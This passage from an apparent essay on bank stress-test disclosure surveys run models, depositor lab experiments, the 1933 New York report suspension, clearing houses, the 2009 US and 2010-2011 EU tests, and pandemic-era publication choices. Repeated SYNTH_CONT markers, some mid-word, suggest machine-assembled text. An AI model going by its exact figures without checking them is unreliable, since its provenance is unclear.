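Much of the disagreement is about what lenders do when the regulator publishes nothing. In Bouvard and colleagues' model, investors withdraw from every bank in bad times, so the regulator has little to lose by publishing. Depositors in Gorton and Ordoñez's model may stay, in which case publishing would cause the withdrawals.

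Models can give different results even under the same condition. In Faria-e-Castro and colleagues' model, cheap public support favours an informative test. In the last extension by Ding and colleagues, cheap support can favour a test that reveals nothing, because the supervisor can deal with weak banks directly and wants traders to do their own research.

According to Carré's summary, Alvarez and Barlevy find that compulsory disclosure can help only when banks' losses spread easily to other banks, while Monnet and Quintin find that opacity is better when there are few buyers for bank assets. Both conditions are likely in a severe crisis, so a regulator would have to judge which matters more.

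### One banking system, two reversals

In a simple example, 10 of 100 banks are weak in good times and 40 in bad times. A weak bank left alone has a 50% chance of failing, and each failure costs society 10, so the expected cost is 5 per weak bank. If the regulator names the weak banks, lenders insist that they restore their capital at once, which costs 1 per bank and removes the risk of failure. Publication also costs 60 in total, because banks give up useful but unusual lending to look good in the test.

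| Assumption about bad times | Good times: cost of silence / publication | Bad times: cost of silence / publication | Best policy in bad times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named banks can raise capital | 50 / 70 | 200 / 100 | Publish |
| Nobody will supply capital | 50 / 70 | 200 / 300 | Stay silent |
| Nobody will supply capital, and lenders leave every bank if they hear nothing | 50 / 70 | 600 / 300 | Publish |

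In the first row, the regulator should publish only in bad times, when there are enough weak banks to justify the fixed cost of 60. The second row changes only the supply of capital. Each named bank now has to sell assets in a falling market, at a cost of 6 to itself and other holders, so the regulator should stay silent in bad times. Publishing would be better again if more than half of the 40 banks could find capital, so a public fund would not have to cover them all.

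In the third row, capital is still unavailable but lenders are more nervous. If the regulator stays silent, all 100 banks lose their funding and have to sell assets, whereas only the 40 weak banks do if it publishes. Forced sales are just as costly as in the second row, but the regulator should now publish because silence would cause more of them.

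## Evidence from laboratory bank runs and from periods when bank reports were withheld

In the last example, the best policy in bad times depended on whether lenders pull out of every bank when they get no information. Evidence from real crises rarely settles this question, because governments change much else at the same time as their disclosure policy. Economists have therefore asked volunteers to play depositors in a laboratory, and looked for banks that went through the same crisis under different publication rules.

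### Telling depositors which banks are weak

In *Bank instability*, König-Kersting, Trautmann and Vlahu (2020) recruited 432 people in Heidelberg and Mannheim and divided them into groups of three, with each group acting as one bank's depositors. Each participant decided once whether to withdraw, without seeing the others' decisions. The payoff depended on the type of bank.

| Bank | Stay, nobody else withdraws | Stay, one other withdraws | Stay, both others withdraw | Withdraw alone | All three withdraw |
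|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | €2.10 | €2.10 | 0 | €0.85 | €0.30 |
| Medium | €2.10 | 0 | 0 | €0.60 | €0.20 |
| Weak | €1.50 | 0 | 0 | €0.60 | €0.20 |

Even the weak bank is solvent, since if nobody withdraws, it pays everyone more for waiting than for withdrawing. Before deciding, participants read a statement that their bank was good, medium or weak. Some knew the statement had only a one-in-three chance of being right, which made it no better than a guess. Others knew it was right two times in three, and others knew it was always right. The shares who withdrew are given below, each based on about 48 people.

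| Statement about the bank | Worthless | Right two times in three | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 12.5% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Medium | 31.3% | 33.3% | 15.2% |
| Weak | 25.0% | 47.9% | 39.6% |

Reliable information helped the good banks and hurt the weak ones, although the rise from 25.0 to 39.6 per cent at weak banks is not statistically significant on its own. Fear that others would withdraw seems to have driven much of this, since depositors who expected more withdrawals were much more likely to withdraw themselves. Even a worthless statement had some effect, and König-Kersting and colleagues suspect that the word "good" helped depositors coordinate on leaving their money in the bank, although they knew that it meant nothing.

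A single withdrawal makes a medium or weak bank fail, so small changes in behaviour can cause many failures. A weak bank has a 58 per cent chance of failing at a withdrawal rate of 25 per cent, and a 78 per cent chance at 39.6 per cent. But if a third of all banks are of each type, the rates in the table imply that about 40 per cent of banks fail when the statements are worthless and 39 per cent when they are always right. Full disclosure mostly changed which banks failed. The failure rate was highest, at about 47 per cent, when the statements were half-reliable.

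The experiment also tested whether bad news about one bank leads depositors to withdraw from another. Each participant had money in a second bank, about which nobody published anything, and knew the chance that it was of the same type as the first. When that chance was one in three, the first bank's type gave no information about the second, and participants ignored it. When it was two in three and the news about the first bank was informative, 33 per cent withdrew from the second bank after hearing that the first was weak, compared with 12.5 per cent after hearing that it was good. Naming a weak bank can therefore hurt others that depositors think resemble it. The evidence is thin, however, because withdrawals from the second bank were not significantly higher than when the news about the first was uninformative.

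König-Kersting and colleagues treat weak and strong banks as stand-ins for bad and normal times, which is not quite the comparison needed to test the theories. In Bouvard and colleagues' run model, disclosure always hurts weak banks, and it is worthwhile in bad times because without it the strong banks would fail too. Testing this requires changing what depositors expect of an average bank, but in König-Kersting and colleagues' experiment, participants without useful information always faced the same even mix of good, medium and weak banks.

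### Changing the outlook for the average bank

Chakravarty, Choo and colleagues (2021), in *Should regulators always be transparent?*, recruited 304 students at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg and paired them as the only two depositors of a bank, each with 400 units (about €5.33) on deposit. If either withdraws early, the bank collapses and is worth only 400 units in total. A student who withdraws alone gets all 400 and the other gets nothing, while two who withdraw together get 200 each. If both wait, each receives the bank's long-term return.

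In the weak outlook, the return was equally likely to be any multiple of 50 from 0 to 500, with an average of 250. In the strong outlook, it ranged from 300 to 800 and averaged 550. Some students learned the exact return before deciding, and others knew only the outlook. They played 36 rounds with randomly chosen partners, and the experimenters paid them for two of them.

When the return is below 400, a student who cares only about money should withdraw regardless of what the other student does. At 400 or more, the student earns more by doing what the other does, as in the run model. A student who knows only the outlook should therefore withdraw when it is weak, but may well wait when it is strong.

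| Outlook | Early withdrawals without disclosure | Early withdrawals with disclosure | Banks that collapse without disclosure | Banks that collapse with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 95% | 78% | Almost all | 89% |
| Strong | 30% | 34% | 51% | 50% |

The withdrawal rates with disclosure are averages that weight each possible return equally. The shares of banks that collapse follow from the withdrawal rates if the pairing is random.

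Disclosure clearly helped when the outlook was weak. Students who received no information about the return almost always withdrew, even though three of the eleven possible returns were high enough to make waiting worthwhile. When students learned that the return was one of those three, withdrawals fell to 38 per cent. This pattern is close to what the run model predicts for bad times.

For the strong outlook, Chakravarty and colleagues report the opposite effect, a statistically significant rise in withdrawals. A return of 400 or less led to withdrawals 77 per cent of the time and a return of 550 or more led to them 14 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent when nothing was disclosed.

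More withdrawals did not lead to more collapses, though. Disclosure concentrated withdrawals at the banks with low returns, where both depositors often left at once, so two withdrawals destroyed only one bank. The banks that survived were also the more valuable ones. Students in the strong outlook earned €17.96 on average with disclosure and €16.39 without it, although part of the difference may come from a bonus for correctly guessing the other depositor's choice. The experiment is therefore good evidence that disclosure helps in bad times, but much weaker evidence that it does harm in good times.

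When the outlook was strong, withholding information about banks helped less in the laboratory than in the run model. In the model, nobody leaves an average bank once enough banks are sound, but in the laboratory three in ten depositors still withdrew, enough to make half the banks fail. Real banks can survive some withdrawals, so the same nervousness might do less damage outside the laboratory, and withholding information in good times might therefore help more than it did in the experiment.

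The same figure can also frighten people more in good times than in bad. A return of 450 was good news when the outlook was weak and bad news when it was strong. Students put the chance that the other depositor would withdraw at 28 per cent under the weak outlook and 42 per cent under the strong one. Their own withdrawal rates differed less (32 and 44 per cent), and that difference could be due to chance.

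In an experiment by Banerjee and Maier (2016), as described by Chakravarty and colleagues, depositors saw either one public figure covering five banks or a separate figure for each. The separate figures caused more runs when the news was pessimistic and fewer when it was optimistic. This is compatible with the results above because "pessimistic" describes the announcement, not what depositors believed beforehand. Chakravarty and colleagues also found that a disappointing figure increased withdrawals in both outlooks. Disclosure still reduced withdrawals overall in the weak outlook because nearly everyone withdrew when no figure was released, so bad figures could add few withdrawals and good ones could prevent many.

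These experiments leave out much of what makes the real decision hard. The regulator always disclosed or never did, so students could not infer anything from its silence, and the problem of commitment did not arise. The stakes were a few euros. A bank with two depositors also behaves differently from one with thousands, though group size may matter less than one would expect. Chakravarty and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups of 10 and groups of 70 to 90 withdrew at similar rates when waiting seemed fairly safe. Other research suggests that larger groups do worse when one withdrawal is enough to bring down the bank.

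### New York after the bank holiday of 1933

In the 1930s, American banks had to publish summaries of their balance sheets in local newspapers several times a year. In March 1933, during a nationwide panic, the federal government closed every bank for four days, said that only solvent ones would reopen, and cancelled that month's reports. The national regulator then had nationally chartered banks resume publishing, but New York's state regulator judged that depositors were still "panic-stricken" and suspended the reports of state-chartered banks until 1935.

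Depositors in the same state could therefore choose between banks that published their figures and banks that did not. Anderson and Copeland (2020) compared the two groups in *Information Management in Times of Crisis*. They obtained the missing balance sheets from a Rand McNally directory sold to bankers, which ordinary depositors were unlikely to see. They left out banks in New York City, Albany and Buffalo, many of which were larger and had a different kind of business. Their data cover 771 banks in June 1931 and 661 in June 1933, mostly small lenders that relied on local savers.

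The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in deposits at national banks from the change at state banks. If deposits fell 14 per cent at national banks and 10 per cent at state banks, the estimated effect of secrecy would be about 4 percentage points. The calculation also adjusts for permanent differences between banks, for conditions common to all banks in each half-year, and for each bank's size, capital, cash and securities.

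| State banks compared with national banks | 1933 | 1934, with deposit insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Federal Reserve | +4.4% | +1.3% (not significant) |
| Non-members | +3.4% | +1.7% (not significant) |

For a bank with $1 million of deposits, secrecy in 1933 was worth about $34,000 to $44,000 in deposits. Deposits at a typical national bank in the sample were 13 to 14 per cent lower in 1933 than in the previous two years, so secrecy might have prevented a quarter to a third of such a loss. That is a useful amount, but far too small to make the difference between calm and a general run.

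Members and non-members had similar results, so the effect probably did not come from access to Federal Reserve loans, which non-members lacked. Anderson and Copeland also ran the same calculation for neighbouring New Jersey, where the state regulator had not suspended reports, and found no advantage for state banks in either year. The New Jersey estimates are less precise, but none is above zero, which is evidence against the idea that some other reform of 1933 favoured state banks everywhere.

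Deposit insurance began at the start of 1934, and Anderson and Copeland conclude that depositors with insured savings no longer cared about balance sheets, so withholding them no longer helped. The shrinking gap fits this explanation but does not prove it, because the panic was also a year old by then and the estimate for non-members only halved.

State banks were already doing better by June 1933, three months after the holiday, which left little time for national banks' new reports to appear in newspapers and alarm depositors. Depositors may instead have reacted to the state's announcement, or to what they expected national banks to publish.

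Comparing rival banks also cannot show whether secrecy made the banking system as a whole safer. If a saver moved $1,000 from a national bank to a state bank in the same town, the gap between their deposits would widen by $2,000, but total deposits would not change. If every bank had stopped publishing reports, that saver might have left the money where it was or taken it home in cash.

#### What depositors already knew

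Anderson and Copeland's advice is nearly the opposite of what the run model implies. They recommend that regulators require disclosure in normal times but remember the value of suppressing information about individual banks in a crisis. According to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, they worry that publishing such information in a crisis can start runs on solvent banks.

Yet New York's depositors knew more than the model's investors do when the regulator says nothing, because the government had just closed every bank and promised to reopen only the solvent ones. Reopening therefore showed the public that a bank had passed. Secrecy then hid the details that would have separated the stronger passing banks from the weaker ones. In Goldstein and Leitner's theory, the regulator should do much the same in bad times, naming the worst banks without revealing differences among the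 rest.

The run model also allows for this. In the earlier example, where 50 of 100 banks were sound, once the regulator had singled out 20 weak banks, it could safely stay silent about the rest. The New York result is therefore evidence about how much to publish after a government has removed the worst banks, and it offers little evidence about staying silent before then.

A newspaper balance sheet also differed from a stress test because it was only the bank's own account of its present position. A stress test has official authority and can tell outsiders more that they don't already know, so withholding its results might do more good or more harm than withholding a balance sheet.

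### Clearing houses that published only a total

Before the Federal Reserve opened in 1914, the banks of a large American city settled their debts to each other through a clearing house, an association they owned. In ordinary times, the New York clearing house published figures for each member. According to Anderson and Copeland, *Fighting Financial Crises* (Gorton and Tallman, 2018) describes how the clearing house stopped runs on some members by instead publishing a single combined balance sheet for all its members.

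To borrow from the clearing house in a panic, a member bank pledged assets and received loan certificates, which the other members agreed to accept in place of cash when settling debts. If the borrower failed and its pledged assets did not cover the loan, the members shared the loss.

Joint responsibility changes what depositors need to know. Suppose ten banks each owe depositors 90 and report assets of 100, but two of them have assets worth only 80, which is 10 less than they owe. If every bank stands alone, a depositor who cannot tell them apart has a one-in-five chance of being in a bank that cannot repay everyone. Knowing that the ten banks together have assets of 960 against deposits of 900 does not reassure him.

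If the ten banks guarantee each other's deposits in full, the eight sound banks' combined capital of 80 can easily cover a shortfall of 20. The depositor can then check the combined balance sheet to see whether the group as a whole can pay, and no longer needs to know which banks are weak.

The actual guarantee covered only the certificates, not the deposits. It helped depositors indirectly, because a bank that could pay other banks in certificates could keep its cash for customers. In several of the worst panics, banks also restricted cash withdrawals, so part of the calm may have come from depositors being unable to run.

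Clearing houses checked the banks they vouched for. A Cato Institute critique of Gorton and Tallman points out that they went to great lengths to verify a bank's solvency before lending to it, and never rescued an insolvent one. Their members had good reason to be careful because they would bear the losses. The lenders therefore learned more about banks during a panic, even though the public was told less.

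In the run model, a guarantee of this kind reduces c, the loss that early withdrawals inflict on those who stay. If it halves c from 14 to 7 per cent in the earlier example, the share of sound banks at which silence begins to work falls from 0.625 to

p* = (3.5 − 6)/8 + 1/2 ≈ 0.19.

Withholding information would then prevent a run even if four in five banks were weak. The clearing-house episodes are therefore consistent with the model, as a case in which information was withheld while a guarantee was in place. They are also consistent with Gorton and Ordoñez's theory, in which secrecy works only alongside emergency lending.

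New York in 1933 is a less clear case, because formal insurance began only after secrecy had been in force for most of a year. Official screening and the prospect of insurance may have had some of the same effect as insurance itself. In neither episode did a regulator withhold information during a panic without either checking the banks or offering support. The closest test is the weak outlook in Chakravarty and colleagues' laboratory experiment, where depositors had no guarantee and no news, and 95 per cent of their decisions were to withdraw.

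## What supervisors published in the crises of 2009 to 2011 and 2020

New York's regulator withheld banks' figures in 1933 to calm depositors, but in 2009 the Federal Reserve published such figures to calm investors. European supervisors followed the Fed's example in 2010 and 2011, with much less success. When the pandemic began in 2020, the authorities disagreed about whether to run their usual tests, and at first none published pandemic results for individual banks.

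### The American test of 2009

In February 2009, American supervisors began testing the 19 largest bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. The Federal Reserve published the results on 7 May in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). In the harsher of two scenarios, the 19 firms would lose about $600 billion over 2009 and 2010, including 9.1 per cent of their loans, a higher two-year loss rate than American banks had suffered in the 1930s.

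Each firm needed enough capital to finish 2010 with at least 6 per cent of risk-weighted assets, including at least 4 per cent in common equity. Common equity is the ordinary shareholders' stake, which absorbs losses before other kinds of capital such as preferred shares. Based on their figures for the end of 2008, ten firms fell short by a total of $185 billion. By May they had closed about $110 billion of that gap by selling businesses, converting preferred shares into common equity and earning more than the scenario assumed. The supervisors asked for the remaining $75 billion.

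Citigroup accounts for most of the difference. It started $92.6 billion short, half of the total shortfall, and ended $5.5 billion short after supervisors counted, among other things, its offer to exchange preferred shares for common ones. Such an exchange brings in no new money but changes who bears the first losses, which is what supervisors wanted because the firms had almost no shortage of capital overall.

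The Federal Reserve named each firm and its shortfall. Bank of America needed $33.9 billion, Wells Fargo $13.7 billion and the car-loan company GMAC $11.5 billion. The Federal Reserve also divided every firm's projected losses into eight categories. For example, American Express was projected to lose 20.2 per cent of its credit card loans in the scenario, and Bank of America 23.5 per cent. The supervisors had published their methods two weeks earlier. They believed that greater clarity would reduce uncertainty and restore confidence.

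The Treasury already owned $216 billion of preferred shares in the 19 firms, equal to about a quarter of their main regulatory capital at the end of 2008, and it offered more to any firm that could not raise enough privately. The ten firms with a shortfall had a month to write a plan and six months to carry it out. By November, they had added more than $77 billion of common equity, according to the Dallas Fed (2009). Only GMAC had to draw on the government's offer, as Schuermann notes in *Stress Testing in Wartime and in Peacetime* (2016), and many of the other firms' share sales were oversubscribed.

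*Stress Testing During Times of War* (Judge, 2020) cites research showing that before the test, investors had a good idea of which banks lacked capital but did not know how much each one needed. The test revealed the size of the gaps, which were smaller than many had feared.

### Europe in 2010 and 2011

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors, which brought together national regulators, tested 91 banks in 20 countries and published the results on 23 July 2010. Its *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) reported that seven banks fell below the 6 per cent pass mark, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Supervisors published each bank's main results and its holdings of government debt, which investors were especially worried about that summer.

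European banks also had plenty of public capital. CEBS (2010) said in its press release that the banks' combined ratio would fall from 10.3 to 9.2 per cent. The 9.2 per cent included 1.2 percentage points from €197 billion of government capital, so the ratio would have been about 8 per cent without it. But the supervisors had no authority to inject large amounts of new capital if the test revealed big gaps. Judge sees this lack of authority as one explanation for the favourable results, and points out that everyone knew about it.

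Markets barely reacted to the results, according to studies that Judge cites. The test had found no shortfall at Ireland's four largest banks, which turned out to need €24 billion months later.

The new European Banking Authority took over the EU-wide stress test in 2011. In the scenario described in its *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011), national output was 4 percentage points below forecast and the government bonds that banks held for trading lost value. The authority let banks count capital raised by the end of April towards their results. Without that capital, 20 banks would have fallen below the 5 per cent pass mark, with a shortfall of €26.8 billion. When the authority published the results in July, eight banks were still short, by €2.5 billion in total.

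This resembled the policy Orlov and colleagues recommend, in which banks raise capital before a revealing test, except that here only banks afraid of failing had to act. Supervisors published more detail than in 2010, with spreadsheets covering each of the 90 banks. The European Central Bank said in *ECB welcomes the publication of the EU-wide stress test* (2011) that this gave the market all the information it needed to judge the banks' resilience.

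Investors could check the calculations, but Schuermann considered the €2.5 billion total too small to be credible. In the test's projections, 42 per cent of banks covered all their losses from profits, compared with 16 per cent in the American test of 2009.

| | United States, May 2009 | Europe, July 2010 | Europe, July 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 19 | 91 | 90 |
| Banks short of capital | 10 | 7 | 8 |
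| Shortfall at publication | $75 billion | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Published for each bank | Losses by type, revenue, capital and shortfall | Main results and government debt holdings | Detailed spreadsheets |
| Money for new shortfalls | Treasury ready to invest | National governments, some with weak finances | National governments, some with weak finances |

### One pandemic, several answers

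Banks entered the pandemic in better condition. The largest euro-area banks had raised their common equity from less than 7 per cent of risk-weighted assets in 2007 to almost 15 per cent in 2019, according to *Macroprudential Stress Testing Under Great Uncertainty* (de Guindos, 2021). The crisis also started outside the banks, when governments closed much of the economy to slow the virus. Governments and central banks responded quickly with loans and grants.

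On 12 March 2020, the European Banking Authority postponed its EU-wide test until 2021 so that banks could concentrate on keeping their operations running and supporting customers. In June it published figures on the capital and loans of 127 individual banks at the end of 2019, but no estimate of how the pandemic would affect them.

The Bank of England cancelled its regular test of eight major lenders on 20 March 2020 to let them focus on households and businesses. In May it published its own rough estimate of how the major banks would fare as a group.

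The Federal Reserve went ahead with its regular test, although it had designed the scenario before the pandemic. It had recently made the results part of each bank's capital requirement, so cancelling would have been awkward. In the scenario, unemployment peaked at 10 per cent, but the actual rate had already reached 14.7 per cent in April 2020.

The Federal Reserve therefore added what it called a sensitivity analysis, with three possible paths for the economy: a quick recovery (shaped like a V on a chart), a slow one (a U) and a double recession (a W). Unemployment peaked at between 15.6 and 19.5 per cent in these scenarios. On 25 June the Federal Reserve published each bank's results under the old scenario, but only totals for the three pandemic scenarios, in which loan losses across 34 banks ranged from $560 billion to $700 billion. It said several banks would come close to the minimum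 capital ratio in the two slower recoveries, but did not name them.

Readers could see how each bank would fare in an outdated recession scenario, but not in the recession that was under way.

The European Central Bank (ECB) published its own analysis in July. It covered 86 banks with about 80 per cent of the euro area's banking assets, and used a central and a severe pandemic scenario. De Guindos, the ECB's vice-president, writes that the aim was to find weaknesses early and give a timely view of the whole sector. Unlike in the EU-wide tests, the ECB ran the calculations without involving the banks. This saved time and spared the banks' staff work, but it gave the ECB less information and no chance to discuss the estimates with the banks. Both drawbacks would have made individual results harder to defend.

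| Authority | Regular test for 2020 | First pandemic estimate | Combined capital ratio in that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Cancelled | May, totals only | Falls from 14.8% to about 11% |
| Federal Reserve | Published for each bank in June | June, totals only | Falls from 12.0% to between 9.5% and 7.7% |
| European Central Bank | EU-wide test postponed to 2021 | July, totals only | Falls from 14.5% to 12.6% or 8.8% |

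The authorities disagreed about the regular test, but both published only totals in their first pandemic estimates. This matches one prediction of Bouvard and colleagues, that regulators publish totals after a moderate shock and individual banks' results after a large one. The pandemic was an enormous shock to the economy but a moderate one to the banks, because they had enough capital.

#### What the totals left out

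A combined ratio can hide weak banks. Ten banks of equal size average 8.8 per cent if eight have 10 per cent and two have 4 per cent, which is below the usual minimum of 4.5. De Guindos acknowledges that capital losses in the severe scenario could be significant for some banks, but investors did not learn which ones.

Judge, writing just before the American results came out, feared that publishing only totals would make creditors more nervous. If one bank then reported bad news, creditors might wonder what else the Federal Reserve was hiding. Randal Quarles, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had explained that the sensitivity analysis was far less rigorous than the usual test, which made results for individual banks less reliable.

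Quarles's reason is sound if the errors differ from bank to bank. Suppose the estimate for each of 34 equally large banks is typically wrong by 2 percentage points, and the errors are unrelated. Many of them cancel out in the average, which is typically wrong by only

2/√34 ≈ 0.34 percentage points.

If the errors in the banks' results are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the total is much more reliable than any single result. But if the Federal Reserve misjudged something that affected every bank alike, such as how far government aid would help borrowers, the errors would not cancel. If all 34 estimates were 2 points too low, for example, the average would be 2 points too low as well. The comparison between banks would still be accurate, because the error would be the same for each of them. In that case, the Federal Reserve withheld the comparison between banks, which was more reliable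 than the combined figures it published.

Both kinds of error were likely in 2020. Nobody knew how well government aid would work. Banks also differed in how much they had lent to hotels, airlines and oil companies, and a quick analysis could easily get those differences wrong.

Nobody ran on the large American banks after the June results, so the fears that Judge described did not come true. But this is weak evidence that publishing only totals is enough in a crisis, because the banks had much more capital than in 2009 and the central bank was supporting markets on a huge scale.

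#### The same limits for every bank

The Federal Reserve was not naming weak banks, so it could not easily order only those banks to save capital. Instead, it told all the large banks not to buy back their shares in the third quarter and capped their dividends. In March, the ECB had asked all the banks it supervised to stop paying dividends. Such limits do not reveal which banks are weak, but they also restrict strong banks.

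The American cap on dividends depended partly on each bank's recent income. Wells Fargo's earnings had fallen so far that it had to cut its dividend within weeks, which exposed its weakness anyway.

Lael Brainard, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, voted against the June decision because it still let the banks pay dividends. She argued that this would deplete capital they might need and might then force them to restrict credit during the recovery. Unlike Judge's criticism, which was about what the public should know, her dissent was about how much capital banks should keep.

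#### Names in December

In September the Federal Reserve announced two new scenarios and promised results for each bank by the end of the year. It published the results for 33 banks on 18 December. It projected that the banks would lose more than $600 billion in total and that, in the harsher scenario, their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.2 to 9.6 per cent. The Federal Reserve then let banks resume share buybacks within limits. Brainard dissented again because she wanted smaller payouts.

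The delay fits Quarles's explanation, because by December the supervisors had newer data and had been able to run their full models. But a supervisor that names banks only when it expects the results to reassure people could also have waited until then, because banks had by that time set aside large sums for bad loans and vaccines were on the way.

The timing of the promise favours Quarles's explanation. In September, the Federal Reserve committed to publishing each bank's results, before it had them and before the successful vaccine trials of November. But it already knew that markets had recovered, so a more cautious motive may have played some part.

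### Different rules for wartime and peacetime

Schuermann, who helped design the 2009 test, argues that supervisors should publish a lot in a crisis ("wartime") and perhaps less in calm periods ("peacetime"). In 2009 investors no longer trusted the banks' reported capital ratios, which had looked healthy just before the crisis, or the supervisors who relied on those ratios. So supervisors had to show enough of their working for outsiders to check it.

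This reason for disclosure differs from the one in the run model, where investors believe whatever the regulator publishes, so the regulator only needs to name the sound banks. Schuermann's regulator also has to publish losses by type of loan, because nobody would believe a bare list of sound banks.

Under his argument, disclosure depends on trust in the supervisor, which may not follow the economic cycle. In 2020 the economy was in a far worse state than in a normal recession, but the Federal Reserve had been publishing stress tests for a decade. Investors had less need to check its calculations, so by this reasoning publishing totals was easier to justify in June 2020 than it would have been in 2009.

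Schuermann thinks a crisis test needs detailed disclosure, a severe scenario, projected losses large enough to match that scenario, and public money for banks that can't raise capital themselves. The European tests of 2010 and 2011 had detailed disclosure but not enough of the other three.

Schuermann sees less need for the supervisor to publish so much once banks have been recapitalised and trust has returned, partly because its verdict may draw attention away from what banks report about themselves. He wants banks to keep disclosing a lot at all times. By 2026 he had come to put more weight on disclosure by supervisors too and thought more of it was desirable on the whole, but he warned that investors know supervisors hold confidential information and will look for meaning in what they choose to release.

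In 2010 Daniel Tarullo, then a member of the Federal Reserve's board, warned about carrying the crisis practice over into calm times. The *Capital Study Report* (2014) reflected a similar concern and proposed that supervisors publish results for each bank during crises and only totals in normal times. The report came from the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a private research group whose members come mainly from finance, business, law and universities.

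The committee gave several reasons for withholding names in normal times. Analysts have less reason to study a bank if the supervisor is about to publish similar findings for free. Banks may make poor investments to look good in the test, and investors may give the official results more weight than they deserve. In a crisis, these drawbacks matter less than helping investors tell good banks from bad ones.

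The committee's agreement with Schuermann is weaker evidence than it looks, because the committee commissioned papers from him and from Goldstein and Sapra and drew on both in its report. A survey for the same report, by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, also gives evidence against their shared view. Oliver Wyman interviewed about ten people, including bank analysts and executives. They generally found the Federal Reserve's test results more useful than banks' own because every bank faces the same test. One complained that banks' disclosures about credit become very detailed when credit goes bad and disappear when it is good.

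The proposal also requires someone to decide when a crisis has begun. As in the first model by Bouvard and colleagues, switching from publishing totals to publishing results for named banks would itself be bad news, so a supervisor might delay the switch until the crisis was obvious to everyone.

In June 2020 the Federal Reserve did nearly the reverse of what the committee had proposed. It published each bank's results for a scenario it had written in normal times, but only combined results for its analysis of the crisis. A rule that based disclosure only on the state of the economy would have required it to publish bank-by-bank estimates that it considered unreliable.

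### Bad news and the means to deal with it

Judge agrees that supervisors should reveal more as distrust increases, but she focuses on why they often won't. A supervisor with no means of dealing with hidden losses has good reason not to look too closely for them, because finding them could start the panic it was trying to prevent.

Secrecy is only a partial solution. A useful test needs a lot of new data from banks, and sometimes from firms that bank supervisors don't normally oversee, so people find out that something is going on. Investors then know that the supervisor is worried but not what it has found, which may be worse than knowing the results.

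In the United States, Congress must approve any large amount of public capital for banks. It would like to know how much capital the banks need before it votes, but supervisors are afraid to find out until after the vote. Congress broke this deadlock in 2008 by giving the Treasury very broad powers, but only after the investment bank Lehman Brothers had failed. The relief law of March 2020 provided more money for the economy but gave regulators less freedom to use it, and Judge was unsure whether the law would be enough in a panic.

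She proposes letting the Treasury guarantee the debts of financial firms for up to two years, so that lenders would have no reason to leave while supervisors investigated. The supervisors would then have to report to Congress on where the losses were, and Congress would decide which firms to recapitalise. The guarantee would give supervisors time to run an honest test, but it might encourage firms to expect a rescue and give a politically appointed Treasury secretary a great deal of power.

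Feldberg and Metrick (2021), in *Stress Tests and Policy*, are more worried about publication itself. They argue that a bank's main product is safe debt, such as deposits that customers can hold without studying the bank's loans, and that publishing results gives customers something to study. They accept that the 2009 results reassured markets, but warn that one very bad result could cause a panic when calm times are giving way to a crisis. They advise caution about publishing much more than the Federal Reserve already does. They also advise caution about revealing the models behind the test, and quote a later warning from Tarullo that banks could game those models.

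Judge thinks a test can do the most good at this same early stage, because supervisors can tell from the first signs of trouble where to look and still have time to act. Whether she or Feldberg and Metrick are right about publishing at that stage depends on how likely the trouble is to grow and on whether support is ready.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a slowdown has a one-in-five chance of becoming a crisis. If supervisors wait to publish a bad result and the crisis comes, the delay will cause society a loss of 30, so the expected loss from waiting is 6. Publishing now would cause a loss of 10 if frightened lenders left and nobody replaced their money, but only 2 if guarantees were ready. At these odds, supervisors should publish only if they have the guarantees. If the chance of a crisis rises above one in three, they should publish even without guarantees, because the expected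 loss from waiting would exceed 10.

### What so few cases can show

The amount of detail published cannot explain why the American stress test succeeded and the European ones did not, although these episodes are often used to show that detailed disclosure works in a crisis. American and European supervisors all published results for each bank between 2009 and 2011, and the European test of 2011 was among the most detailed and the least convincing.

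The tests did differ in how much capital they required banks to raise, and those that required more tended to have more rescue money available. Schuermann considers the tests of Ireland in 2011 and Spain in 2012 credible. The Spanish test found that seven banking groups needed €57 billion, although the European test a year earlier had not required any of the 25 participating Spanish banks to raise capital. But both countries also had access to European rescue loans by the time they published their results. Honest estimates may have restored confidence, or the loans may have done so. The loans may also have made supervisors willing to publish honest estimates.

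Japan's experience partly separates the effect of money from the effect of information. Judge describes how the government put large amounts of capital into banks in 1998 while still accepting the banks' own optimistic accounts of their loans. The banking system did not recover. In the early 2000s, supervisors made their own, harsher assessments and forced banks to deal with their bad loans, which made recovery possible. This suggests that money is not enough without reliable information. But supervisors improved the information and changed their requirements for banks at the same time, so the recovery does not show what better information achieved by itself.

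The Federal Reserve disclosed more detail as the pandemic went on, publishing aggregate results in June 2020 and results for individual banks in December. By then, however, the economy had improved, the estimates were better and banks had set more aside for losses. Markets were calm in both months, but this shows only that well-capitalised banks with strong public support could withstand either level of disclosure.

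The American test of May 2009 can't be compared with one that made the same demands and offered the same public money but didn't name the firms. Investors would have learned from such a test that the 19 firms needed $75 billion between them, which would have ruled out their worst fears, because no firm could have needed more than the total. They would not have known that Bank of America accounted for 45 per cent of it, or that Citigroup needed only $5.5 billion. But the ten firms that needed capital had six months to raise it, and investors would have identified most of them as soon as they started selling shares.

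## Whether supervisors grade banks more softly in downturns

The tests of 2009 to 2020 covered different banks under different rules, so their results can't show whether supervisors judge the same kind of bank more softly in a downturn. Examination grades are better evidence. American examiners confidentially grade thousands of banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and researchers with access to those grades can compare the ones given to banks with similar accounts in good years and bad years.

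For a bank in a given condition, American examiners have tended to give worse grades in downturns, although the effect is usually small. Most of the evidence thus contradicts the idea that supervisors grade more softly when credit is scarce to keep banks lending, as they may in Shapiro and Zeng's model. Because the grades are secret, this evidence is about leniency, not about how much supervisors tell outsiders.

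### Harsher grades in the credit crunch

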